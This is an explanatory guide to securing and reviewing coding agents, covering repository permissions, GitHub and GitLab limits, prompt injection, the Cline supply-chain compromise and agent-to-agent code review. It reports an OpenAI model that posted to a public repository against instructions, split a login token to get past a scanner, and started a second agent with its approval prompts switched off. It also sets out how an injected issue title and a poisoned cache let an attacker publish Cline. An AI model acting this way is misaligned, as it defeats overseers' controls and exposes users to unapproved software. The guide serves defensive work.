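Credentials should expire soon, because a thief can use a permanent token months after stealing it. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* describes one way to avoid storing long-lived keys. GitLab issues an ID token to a job when it starts, and outside services that trust GitLab accept it. Each token specifies its audience, the services that should accept it, and GitLab advises making that as narrow as possible. An attacker can still use a short-lived token until it expires, which is a reason to limit the agent's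 network access as well.

### Writing, approving, merging and releasing

The rights that matter most here are whether an agent's account can write commits to a branch, approve a pull request, merge it, or release a finished version to users. The table below shows what an attacker could do with one agent under different combinations of these rights. It assumes the main branch accepts only pull requests with one approval from an account other than the author's.

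| Rights of the compromised agent | What it can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and comment | Post private text where outsiders can see it; mislead people and other agents | It can't change any code |
| Write to its own branch | Propose harmful code, and have it run in CI if tests start automatically | Review before the merge |
| Approve others' changes | Supply the missing approval for a bad change | Somebody else has to write and merge it |
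| Write and merge | Add harmful code after an approval, then merge it | A rule that new commits cancel earlier approvals |
| Write to any branch, approve and merge | Add harmful code to another agent's pull request, approve it and merge it | A rule that the last account to push can't be the one that approves |
| Release | Publish any program under the project's name | Nothing in the repository |

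In the library's case, the writing agent needs only its own branch, the reviewing agent needs to comment and approve, and the merging agent needs to merge. None of them needs to release anything. But on GitHub, ordinary write access covers writing, approving and merging, so a project that wants to separate them has to add rules, such as a list of accounts that may push to the main branch. It should also name who may dismiss a review that blocks a merge, because otherwise anyone with write access can dismiss it.

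### Files that change the rules

Some files in a repository control the limits themselves, and an agent that can change them can loosen its own restrictions. CI settings decide which tests run and which secrets they can use. Ownership rules, which GitHub and GitLab keep in a file named CODEOWNERS, list who must approve changes to which files. Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md influence every later session. A project can protect all of these with a few lines in the ownership file:

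```
/.github/workflows/    @library/maintainers
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @library/maintainers
/AGENTS.md             @library/maintainers
```

The lines have an effect only if the project also requires the owners' approval. The group of maintainers should contain only people.

GitLab's configuration file for agents can contain set-up commands that run before the agent starts. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, these commands run with the credentials of whoever starts the agent, so anyone who can edit the file can run commands with a colleague's credentials. The commands also run outside the sandbox, the sealed environment that confines the agent's later work. GitLab recommends protecting the main branch and requiring approval from named owners for any change to the file.

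GitLab reads this file only from the main branch, so an agent's edits to the copy on its own branch have no effect until somebody merges them. An operator should check whether her other tools do the same. She should also check that the sandbox is running, because if the machine lacks the necessary privileges, GitLab starts the agent without a sandbox and only logs a warning in the job's log.

### Limits that GitHub and GitLab set

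GitHub and GitLab both restrict the agents they supply. The table compares Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, with GitLab's flows, which are tasks that one or more agents carry out on GitLab's servers. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request.

| Question | GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | GitLab's flows |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | People with write access; the agent never sees comments from anyone else | Members with at least the Developer role |
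| Where can it push? | One branch, either an existing pull request's or a new one beginning `copilot/` | The ready-made flows use branches such as `duo/fix/`; the project has to protect its main branch |
| Who can approve its work? | Neither the agent nor the person who asked for the change; the agent can't merge either | The merge request counts as the requester's own work, so a rule against approving one's own changes covers her |
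| Does CI wait for a person? | Yes, until somebody with write access agrees, unless an administrator has switched this off | GitLab applies no human approval step to flows and relies on isolation |
| What can it reach on the network? | Destinations that a firewall allows | By default, only the GitLab installation |
| What if it runs on a schedule? | The person who set up the schedule counts as the requester and can't approve the work | Only the account's role limits it |

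Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that GitHub's agent can't reach any repository except the one it is working in. GitHub also destroys the agent's working environment after each session, so nothing left there can affect the next one.

GitHub requires approval before CI runs some tests, because running them means running code that nobody has read, sometimes in a job that holds secrets. GitHub warns that without this step, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or obtain those secrets. It tells reviewers to watch especially for changes to the workflow files, which contain the CI settings.

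The ban on approving covers only the agent that writes code, not GitHub's separate reviewing agent. If administrators let the reviewing agent approve changes, its approval counts towards the required number until a new commit cancels it. They can also limit this permission to certain file paths. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. With both features on, a repository that requires one approval could apparently accept a change written by one GitHub agent and approved by another, after a click from the person who requested it. That person would have obeyed the rule against approving their own agent's work, but no second person would have read the code.

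None of these limits applies to an agent that simply logs in with an ordinary account. It has whatever rights the account has.

### How an outsider's text becomes an action

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and no marker reliably separates them. In a repository, an outsider might write an issue that describes a bug and also contains a request to the agent. An agent that reads the issue may then use its permissions in the repository to do what the outsider asked.

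GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists three conditions that make this most dangerous: the agent can reach private data or change other systems, it reads text from untrusted sources, and it acts without anyone's approval. An operator can greatly reduce the danger by removing any one of them. An agent that sorts strangers' issues has to read untrusted text, so its operator should keep private data and powerful tools away from it or have a person approve its actions.

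Filters help less. GitHub removes hidden text, such as comments that don't show on the page, before its agent sees an issue. This blocks the method described in Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, in which a hidden comment was enough to make GitLab's assistant leak private code, a flaw since patched. But attackers can also put instructions in visible text. GitLab scans for likely injections, and by default its public service only logs them. GitLab's own examples of attacks begin with an injection that the scan has missed.

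The danger grows when agents work together, because they read each other's output. Suppose the library adds an agent that sorts new issues and writes a short task for the writing agent. A stranger can't instruct the writing agent directly, but the sorting agent may copy a request from his issue into the task. The writing agent has reason to trust the task because it comes from the sorting agent's account. A filter that ignores comments from people without write access wouldn't catch the request, since the sorting agent has that access. The writing agent may then repeat it in a pull request, where the reviewing agent reads it.

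GitHub acknowledges that an issue or pull request opened by one automated agent could start another. As a safeguard, a person must still approve CI runs, so a chain of agents can't run the project's workflows by itself. The safeguard is weaker in repositories where an administrator has turned off this approval step.

GitLab suggests splitting an agent that reviews strangers' code into two. A reader agent sees the merge request but has no write access. A writer agent sees only the reader's summary and can only post a comment. GitLab claims this stops malicious instructions in the merge request from spreading, but the reader may repeat them in its summary. GitLab's sample prompt for the writer also has a slot for details of the merge request, which could include a title the outsider wrote. The split still limits the damage, since a misled writer can only post a comment. To keep private text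 out of that comment, the operator should give the reader access only to material that everyone who can see the comment may already read.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers add to their editors. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent, running Claude, to sort new issues in Cline's repository. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could also run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of what followed, says this setup was equivalent to giving every GitHub user the same ability.

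Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and later described it in *Clinejection*. He tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command every time.

The maintainers had limited the sorting agent's token to reading code and writing to issues, so it couldn't change any code. This didn't contain the risk, because the agent's job shared a cache (files GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster) with the job that published a new test version every night. Someone who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline, would then load and run them.

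The tokens for publishing Cline's nightly version could also publish its production version. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher rather than to one version, and on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for both. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone with a nightly token could bypass that step.

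Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, which acted only when he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The maintainers checked a management page that showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous message whose sender claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

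On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. Rizwan reports that the unauthorized version contained no malicious code and that nobody had tampered with the source repository. A supervisor watching only the commits would have seen nothing wrong while users installed a program the maintainers had never approved.

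*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes this as a chain of three agents, in which an attacker used the sorting agent to compromise Cline and install OpenClaw. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody has proved that the attacker got in through the sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he isn't sure the attacker used it. Cline has confirmed the flaw itself.

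Khan's advice and Cline's own changes suggest several remedies that apply to most projects:

- An agent that reads strangers' issues should have no way to run commands or edit files.
- Jobs that hold publishing credentials shouldn't load files from a cache that other jobs can write to.
- Test versions should have their own package and account, as Khan proposed, so that a stolen test token can't publish the main version.
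- A project should publish with short-lived credentials, as Cline now does on npm, and disable the old kind. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who stresses that enabling the new method isn't enough by itself.
- After revoking a token, the operator should try to use it and confirm that it fails.

Cline is also setting deadlines for answering security reports. An earlier reply might have helped the most, because the company received Khan's report a month before the first signs of tampering.

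### When two honest instructions conflict

An agent can also follow the wrong instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company was using internally. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened pull request 287 in the public repository. The sandbox should have prevented this but failed, as technical barriers also did in the Hugging Face incident in July.

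The contest's instructions were reasonable and didn't really contradict OpenAI's. They explained how to submit a result, while OpenAI had decided that the model shouldn't submit one. Most repositories contain similar instructions. A contributor guide may include instructions to open a pull request, comment on an issue or write to a mailing list, and an agent has to follow such rules to be useful. But a project's rules can only govern how an agent does what its operator allows. Operators should state this in the agent's instructions and tell it to stop and ask when a project's rules require anything they haven't permitted.

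A written rule isn't enough, since OpenAI's model already had a clear one. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem. He thinks the model's goal outweighed its instructions, which a better memory wouldn't fix.

OpenAI's account doesn't settle this for the pull request, but another incident in it supports Mowshowitz. When a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, the model split the token in two and later rejoined the pieces. It stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so it hadn't forgotten the scanner. An operator should therefore also withhold any credential that would let the agent post to public repositories.

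OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read the unauthorised text. Six later record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest, so an agent outside OpenAI's control had built on the text. The result was harmless and even useful to the contest, but if the text had contained a trade secret, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

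### Delay and habitual approval

Limits like these slow work down and can defeat their own purpose. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that waiting for a person's approval before CI runs slows feedback on the agent's work, and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the step. Constant requests may also train people to approve without looking. If ten agents each push twelve times a day and every push needs approval before the tests run, the supervisor gets 120 requests a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take two hours, and a minute is too short to read most changes.

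She would do better to set each limit according to how much harm the action can do and how easily she could undo it:

- Reading code, and editing and testing it on the agent's own branch, needs no consent if the tests hold no secrets, can't write to the repository and can't reach the network.
- Comments and pull requests within her own private project need no consent either, but the agent should ask before posting anything in public.
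- Merges should go through the project's gate.
- Releases, new credentials and changes to the protected files need independent human approval.

If this leaves three requests a day, the same two hours give her forty minutes for each.

When actions are judged one at a time, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would allow, as OpenAI's token incident shows. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, OpenAI was testing its own system, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has kept adjusting the system since to reduce needless interruptions.

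In one of the cases the safeguards missed, the model unnecessarily started a second coding agent with its approval prompts switched off. An operator can guard against this by putting any agent started by another under the same limits as the agent that started it.

She can also check the log to see whether people still review requests before approving them. If one person accepts every request within a few seconds, she should stop requiring approval for low-risk actions and see whether the remaining requests get more attention.

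## Having agents review other agents' code

A supervisor who can carefully read only three changes a day has to leave the rest to tests or other agents, or let them go unreviewed. In agent-to-agent review, one agent reads and comments on another agent's change before it is merged. The reviewer may be a different product or another run of the same one. It usually starts within minutes and can read every change, and agents write code too fast for a person to do the same. It is harder to find out how many bugs the reviewer misses and whether the author missed the same ones.

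### From pull request to approval

The first review often happens before there is a pull request. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes how GitHub's coding agent checks its own work. The agent scans the new code for security flaws, looks for passwords and keys left in the files, compares new dependencies with a list of known vulnerabilities, and reviews the change for quality. It tries to fix what it finds and reports this in the pull request's summary.

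When the pull request opens, the platform can start a separate reviewing agent. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes three settings: one review at the start, a review after every push, or a review when someone requests one in a comment. A single review saves money but can miss the riskiest code. In the library's case, the writing agent added the code that calculates Easter Monday, a notoriously fiddly calculation, only after the first review. A reviewer that ran only once would never have read it.

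The reviewer's comments go back to the author agent, which changes the code or replies. Another agent can also make the repairs. For example, GitHub can pass a reviewer's suggestions to its coding agent, which opens a second pull request that applies them to the first one's branch. The reviewer then checks the code again. In these later reviews, the page first collapses and then hides findings unrelated to the latest changes, according to GitHub's 6 November update, *Copilot code review* (2026). This shortens the page, but a supervisor should open the hidden findings because they may include a real bug in lines the author agent didn't change.

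In the simplest case, the loop ends when the reviewer finds nothing more and approves. @IT's Japanese article *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises a stricter rule used by Anthropic's Claude Code team. A group of checking agents votes on each finding, and only findings with enough votes are published. Each published finding then blocks the merge until somebody fixes the code or closes the discussion with a reason. If the author agent may close discussions itself, a supervisor should read some of its reasons, since it could dismiss a correct finding with a plausible explanation.

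A reviewing agent and an authoring agent can loop indefinitely if each repair introduces a new flaw. The operator therefore needs to limit the number of rounds or the money spent. Three rounds is probably a reasonable limit to start with. Claude Ship lets administrators cap monthly spending on its reviewing and repairing agents. A change that reaches a limit hasn't passed review, so it should go to a person instead of being merged automatically.

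People also need a way to bypass the reviewer when it fails. Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, has an override called "break glass" that lets a person force an approval, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a third-party summary. If people use such an override more and more often, the reviewer is probably raising too many false alarms.

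A team can test an approving agent before any merge depends on it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run Claude Ship's approving agent in an observe-only mode, where they can compare its decisions with those of human reviewers.

### Several reviewers for one change

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven agents review a code change, each looking at one subject, such as security, performance, documentation or the company's own engineering rules. The agents can open other files and search the code. A coordinator agent then removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is, and posts a single comment. The system approves clean code and blocks a merge when it finds a serious problem. Cloudflare had first tried several existing review tools, and many worked well, but none was flexible enough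 for a company of its size. It then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs, but the model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

GitHub has several agents review the same change independently and then combines their findings. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* describes the three tiers GitHub offered in December 2026, called Lite, Balanced and Max.

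| | Cloudflare | GitHub Lite | GitHub Balanced | GitHub Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Up to seven specialists | Four | Three | Eight, across three models |
| Who settles the findings | A coordinator | A vote among the reviewers | An additional reviewer that checks them | An additional reviewer that checks and combines them |
| Median time | 3 min 39 s | About 4 min | About 4 min | 12 min |
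| Median cost of a review | $0.98 | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Issues caught, by GitHub's estimate | No comparable figure | 57% | 61% | 67% |

Cloudflare's figures come from 131,246 reviews over 30 days in March and April 2026. Only 1% of reviews took longer than about ten minutes or cost more than $4.45. sysdesign-wiki gives an average of 2.7 reviews per merge request, so a typical merge request probably cost between two and three dollars. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, but tested Max only on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. Differences in the code may therefore explain part of the gap between Max and the other tiers.

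Suppose 100 changes contain one issue each. At the median prices, Lite would catch 57 of the issues for $19, Balanced 61 for $118, and Max 67 for $790. Each additional issue caught costs about $25 when moving from Lite to Balanced, and about $112 when moving from Balanced to Max. Even $112 is a low price for catching a bug that would have sent wrong bills to thousands of readers, but it is a high price for catching a misleading variable name. GitHub intends Lite for use during development and Max for a final check before the merge.

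Voting and checking fail in different ways. In Lite, a comment appears only if enough reviewers report the same issue. Suppose four reviewers work independently, each has a 20% chance of spotting a certain subtle bug, and a comment needs two votes. At least one reviewer spots the bug in 59% of reviews, but two or more do so in only 18%, so voting filters out most of the correct reports. It also filters out nearly all the false alarms. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, at least one raises it in 19% of reviews, but two or more do so in only 1.4%.

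The checking reviewer in Balanced and Max can keep a finding that only one agent made, and it can open files outside the change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. However, one mistaken checker can also drop a correct finding that several reviewers made.

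Review prices differ much more between companies than between GitHub's tiers. GitLab charges a flat $0.25 per review and says Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 on average. GitLab competes with Anthropic, and the prices don't show how many bugs either product finds.

Some products review certain changes more thoroughly than others. GitHub's 17 November update, *Copilot code review* (2026), introduced an Adaptive setting that gives routine changes a quick pass. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes. Size alone is a poor guide to risk, though. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that its reviewers flagged, although it looked like the kind of routine change people normally approve quickly. An operator who uses an adaptive setting should check that it doesn't give a quick pass to changes in sensitive files just because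 they are short.

### How common it is

The largest count of agent-to-agent review comes from *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), which found 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Agents reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The author and a reviewer were the same product in 208,145 cases and different products in 45,269. These counts overlap because some pull requests had both kinds of review.

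Almost all reviewing of agents' code by other agents is recent. In the first quarter of 2025, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 40 pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote the code and 57 reviewed by a different one. In the third quarter, they found 57,080 and 25,492. They don't use the fourth quarter to measure growth because their data for it are incomplete.

They identified agents by either a fixed phrase that the agent adds to the text of a pull request, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, or an account that only the vendor controls. A branch name beginning with `codex/` wasn't enough, because anyone can choose such a name. Requiring one of these two signs removed 38% of the candidates, nearly all of which had only a branch name to suggest an agent.

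The counts therefore miss any agent that works under a person's account and leaves no identifying phrase, so they are lower bounds. The 8.8%, however, could be too high or too low. Reviewing agents mostly post from vendors' accounts, so they are easier to find than agents that write code. If the code-writing agents that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb missed rarely got an agent review, the true share is lower than 8.8%.

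The study also doesn't show how often agents replaced human reviewers. It covers only reviews by agents, so a person may also have read any of these pull requests. Different products can also run the same model, and one product can run several.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to the first agent review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the code, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. The gap probably reflects which reviewers were in each group. Copilot, with a median of 17.7 minutes, did most of the same-product reviews, while Google's Gemini Code Assist usually started in about half a minute. Usable times were also available for 79% of the different-product pairs but only 32% of the same-product pairs. A person who wants to see a change before the agents have finished with it can't rely on arriving first, so she needs a merge gate that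 waits for her review.

Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products. Devin and Amazon Q, two other agents, left about 65% more comments on their own product's work, while OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. These numbers don't rule out that products are lenient towards their own work, even though leniency might be expected to produce fewer comments. The two groups of pull requests may differ in size, programming language and number of bugs, and a small number of pull requests with very many comments account for the difference in the averages. A lenient reviewer could also leave many comments on minor issues, such as variable names, without mentioning a bug.

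The pull requests themselves may well differ between products. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests but in 10.5% of those on Copilot's. Because the reviewer is the same in both cases, the gap must come at least partly from the pull requests unless CodeRabbit treats the two agents differently, and the data can't show whether it does.

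### Whether reviewers miss the same bugs

A second reviewer helps only by catching bugs that the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of serious bugs when tested alone. If their mistakes are independent, adding the second reviewer reduces the share of bugs missed from 40% to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the bugs that the first missed, adding it only reduces the share to 32% (0.4 × 0.8).

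Some overlap is likely because two runs of one model have the same training, and they often get similar instructions and read the same incomplete documentation. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the programmer Danjou describes having many agents attack each of his changes from different angles. They share a base model, so he expects them to share blind spots. He uses them anyway because a reviewer only has to point out one thing worth a second look, while an author has to get everything right at once. In the end, he relies on fixed checks that he wrote and read himself, and on his own final look at the change.

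Repeating a review catches some missed bugs but not others. A model may miss a bug by chance in one run and find it in the next, or it may miss the bug every time because it lacks information about the relevant rule. Suppose a model always misses 25% of serious bugs and has an independent 20% chance of missing each of the others in every run. One run misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40%. Two runs together miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 28%, and four miss just over 25%. More runs can't bring the figure below 25%.

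GitHub has some evidence that chance matters. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that GitHub compared a single reviewer in its Lite tier with several combined runs. In live use, the combined runs caught a 13.6% larger share of problems than the single reviewer, and each review cost 8% less. GitHub estimated the share caught indirectly, from how much human review a change still needed.

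Different models might also catch some of the bugs that the others consistently miss. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with a budget of $3 per review. Together they caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best set-up with one model. This reduced the share of missed bugs from 38.7% to 33.8%, or by about an eighth.

This helps someone decide how to spend three dollars, but it doesn't test whether the models' mistakes are independent. If each model had its own three dollars and missed 38.7% of the bugs, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 15% of the bugs. In GitHub's test, however, the two models had to share the money. Measuring the overlap would require giving both models the same bugs and a full budget each, then listing what each one missed.

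Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes Rubber Duck, an experimental GitHub feature in which an OpenAI model criticises the work of a Claude model. The OpenAI model reviews Claude's plans, its complicated code, and its tests before Claude runs them. In one test, it found that three files still read a stored value that the new code had stopped writing. With Rubber Duck, Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap to Claude Opus, a stronger model, on a benchmark of programming tasks. But GitHub compared this result with Sonnet working without a reviewer. To show that using a different model family mattered, it would also have to compare the result with Sonnet reviewed by a second Claude model.

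Models may also be more lenient when reviewing code that resembles their own. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research suggesting that language models used as judges may favour output that is familiar or similar to theirs. The pull-request counts can't show whether reviewing agents do this with code, because public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment in which known models review pull requests that do the same thing, with the author hidden and the names and formatting altered. If a reviewer still caught fewer bugs in its own model's code, familiar style couldn't be the reason.

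An operator can run a smaller test on her own project by putting 50 bugs that reached users in the past back into test pull requests, one in each, and having both reviewers read them all. Suppose each reviewer misses 20. If both miss about eight of the same bugs, their mistakes look roughly independent. If they share sixteen or more, the second reviewer adds little, and the money would be better spent on a different model or more tests. She should use a copy of the repository without its later history, since a reviewer could otherwise find the old fix and flag the bug without detecting it in the code.

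### How often reviewers are right

A reviewer's accuracy has two parts. Precision is the share of its findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. A reviewer can easily score well on only one. For example, a reviewer that comments only on obvious crashes will have high precision and low recall.

ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for reviewing agents, measures both on 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. GitHub collected possible issues from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then checked them all against the same criteria. An AI judge decides whether an agent's findings outside this list are valid. GitHub mainly compares agents by their recall on the list, so missing a bug that none of the sources noticed doesn't lower an agent's recall. If all AI models tend to overlook some kind of bug, the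 benchmark will probably understate how often agents miss it.

The companies' own results are mostly good. GitHub found that 75% of the comments from its Balanced tier pointed to real issues, the highest share of its three tiers. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. These two figures aren't comparable, because a doubtful comment that an engineer ignores without marking doesn't count as incorrect in Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also reports that reviewers found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but in 31% of those with fewer than 50.

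Studies of public projects are less encouraging. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at coding agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. The merge rate was 68.37% when only people had commented and 45.20% when only reviewing agents had. They also cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from agents.

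Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame the quality of the comments. Of the 98 pull requests that closed without merging after only agents commented, 60.2% had few comments that matched keywords for serious or important problems. This is weak evidence because they didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been no better. The keywords could also miss useful remarks. "This contains only this year's date" mentions no crash or security hole, but it was the most important comment in the library's case. People also tend to comment on changes they want, so a pull request that only agents discuss may fail because nobody cared about it.

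The share of comments that authors act on is also less informative when the author is an agent. A busy programmer ignores comments she thinks are wrong, but an agent may act on nearly every comment, including the wrong ones, and each needless change risks breaking something. A supervisor should look for cases where the author agent disagreed with the reviewer. If there are none in several hundred comments, the agent is probably doing whatever it is told.

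Checking an agent's findings can take longer than producing them. Help Net Security describes a study by the security company Forescout, which used AI to look for vulnerabilities in networking software. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 separate candidates. Researchers then spent about 80 hours checking them and confirmed 99. Forescout was searching existing code rather than reviewing pull requests, but a team whose reviewing agents produce many doubtful findings will face the same kind of extra work.

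The number of bad changes that reach users matters most. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Agent review was only one part of the team's process, so the improvement may have other causes. Reverts also reflect only the problems that somebody noticed.

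### What still needs tests or people

Agent review can replace much of the first reading that programmers used to do for each other. At Cloudflare, a change often waited hours for a first review, and now agents usually finish one in under four minutes. Agents can also apply more knowledge of a particular subject than the person who would otherwise have read the code. Danjou says reviewing agents find problems in database changes that he would have let through, and he no longer reads most changes line by line.

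Reviewing agents can't replace tests. An agent that only reads code has to predict what the code will do, while a test runs it. In the earlier example, where one agent changed fines from pounds to pence, a reviewer might miss that the reminder letter would give the fine as £60.00, but a good test on the merged code would fail every time. For similar reasons, GitHub runs CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability, alongside its AI reviewers. An operator shouldn't remove a required check just because a reviewing agent usually finds the same problems.

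Some faults appear only once code is in use. Help Net Security cites a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in live systems as code written by engineers and reviewed by their peers. Because both the author and the review differed, the study can't show which accounts for the gap. The result still supports monitoring a program closely after each release, whoever reviewed it.

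Reviewing agents also don't know what nobody has written down. Danjou's examples are a customer who left because of an earlier version of a feature, and half a sentence in a hallway that became a rule. The library's staff might have agreed at a meeting to stop fining children. If the program's documentation still lists fines for every reader, a writing agent could restore the missing fines as a bug fix, and any number of reviewing agents could approve the change because it matches the documentation. Writing down more decisions helps every later agent, but some will always be missing, so someone who knows them has to review changes that affect what the program is for.

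Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among the people responsible for it, as both Cloudflare and Anthropic mention. When agents do all the reading, they may catch the bugs, but nobody learns how the program works. The programmer who has to fix the fines code at midnight may then be reading it for the first time. Having people read some changes is therefore worthwhile even when the agents find nothing wrong.

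## Deciding which changes a person must review

Most teams can't have a person read every change their agents make, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. The loosest rule is to require no human review. One small team at OpenAI adopted this rule and has described the results in some detail.

### OpenAI's agent-written repository

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests, CI settings and documentation. By February 2026 the repository held about a million lines, the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo, who led the work, estimates that it took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built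 a version by hand to compare.

Ryan Lopopolo says in an interview with Aakash, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, that about 250,000 of the million lines are Markdown, a plain-text format for documents, rather than program code. The product is itself an agent for office work, so it contains a lot of written instructions.

Lopopolo banned handwritten code because OpenAI wanted to sell agents that could do a whole job, and he could find out what Codex lacked only by refusing to do the job for it. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he recalls that the work went ten times slower for the first month and a half than if he had done it himself. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers looked for the missing tool or information and had Codex build it.

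The OpenAI team stopped requiring human review because the company could pay for more agents, but its engineers had no more time to review their work. An engineer now describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and repeats the process until they all approve. Codex often merges the change too. Human review of pull requests is optional, and by April 2026 most of it happened after the merge. The team also told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging. Until then, the agent that wrote a change had accepted every comment, and some changes were revised repeatedly without being settled.

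The repository has few merge gates. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, waiting slows a team down more than correcting mistakes does. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes.

The team relies heavily on automatic rules in place of human reviewers, and enforces them with tests and linters, which are programs that check code without running it. The code has a fixed set of layers, from data types to the user interface, and a change fails the check if it makes one layer depend on another in the wrong direction. Other rules cover names, logging and file size. Each error message includes repair instructions, so the agent that broke the rule can fix the problem itself.

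When an engineer notices a new kind of mistake, the team tries to write a rule to prevent it. Lopopolo's example is an alert caused by a missing timeout (a limit on how long a program waits for an answer). He would have Codex add the timeout and change the reliability guide to require one for every network call. Reviewing agents can then check later changes against the guide.

Even with the rules in place, Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including the bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) links this cleanup to the arrival of the third engineer, when pull requests began to come in faster than the team could review them. One day a week was still not enough. The team then wrote down its main principles and set agents to search regularly for code that departs from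 them. These agents open small pull requests with fixes, and a person can check most of them in under a minute.

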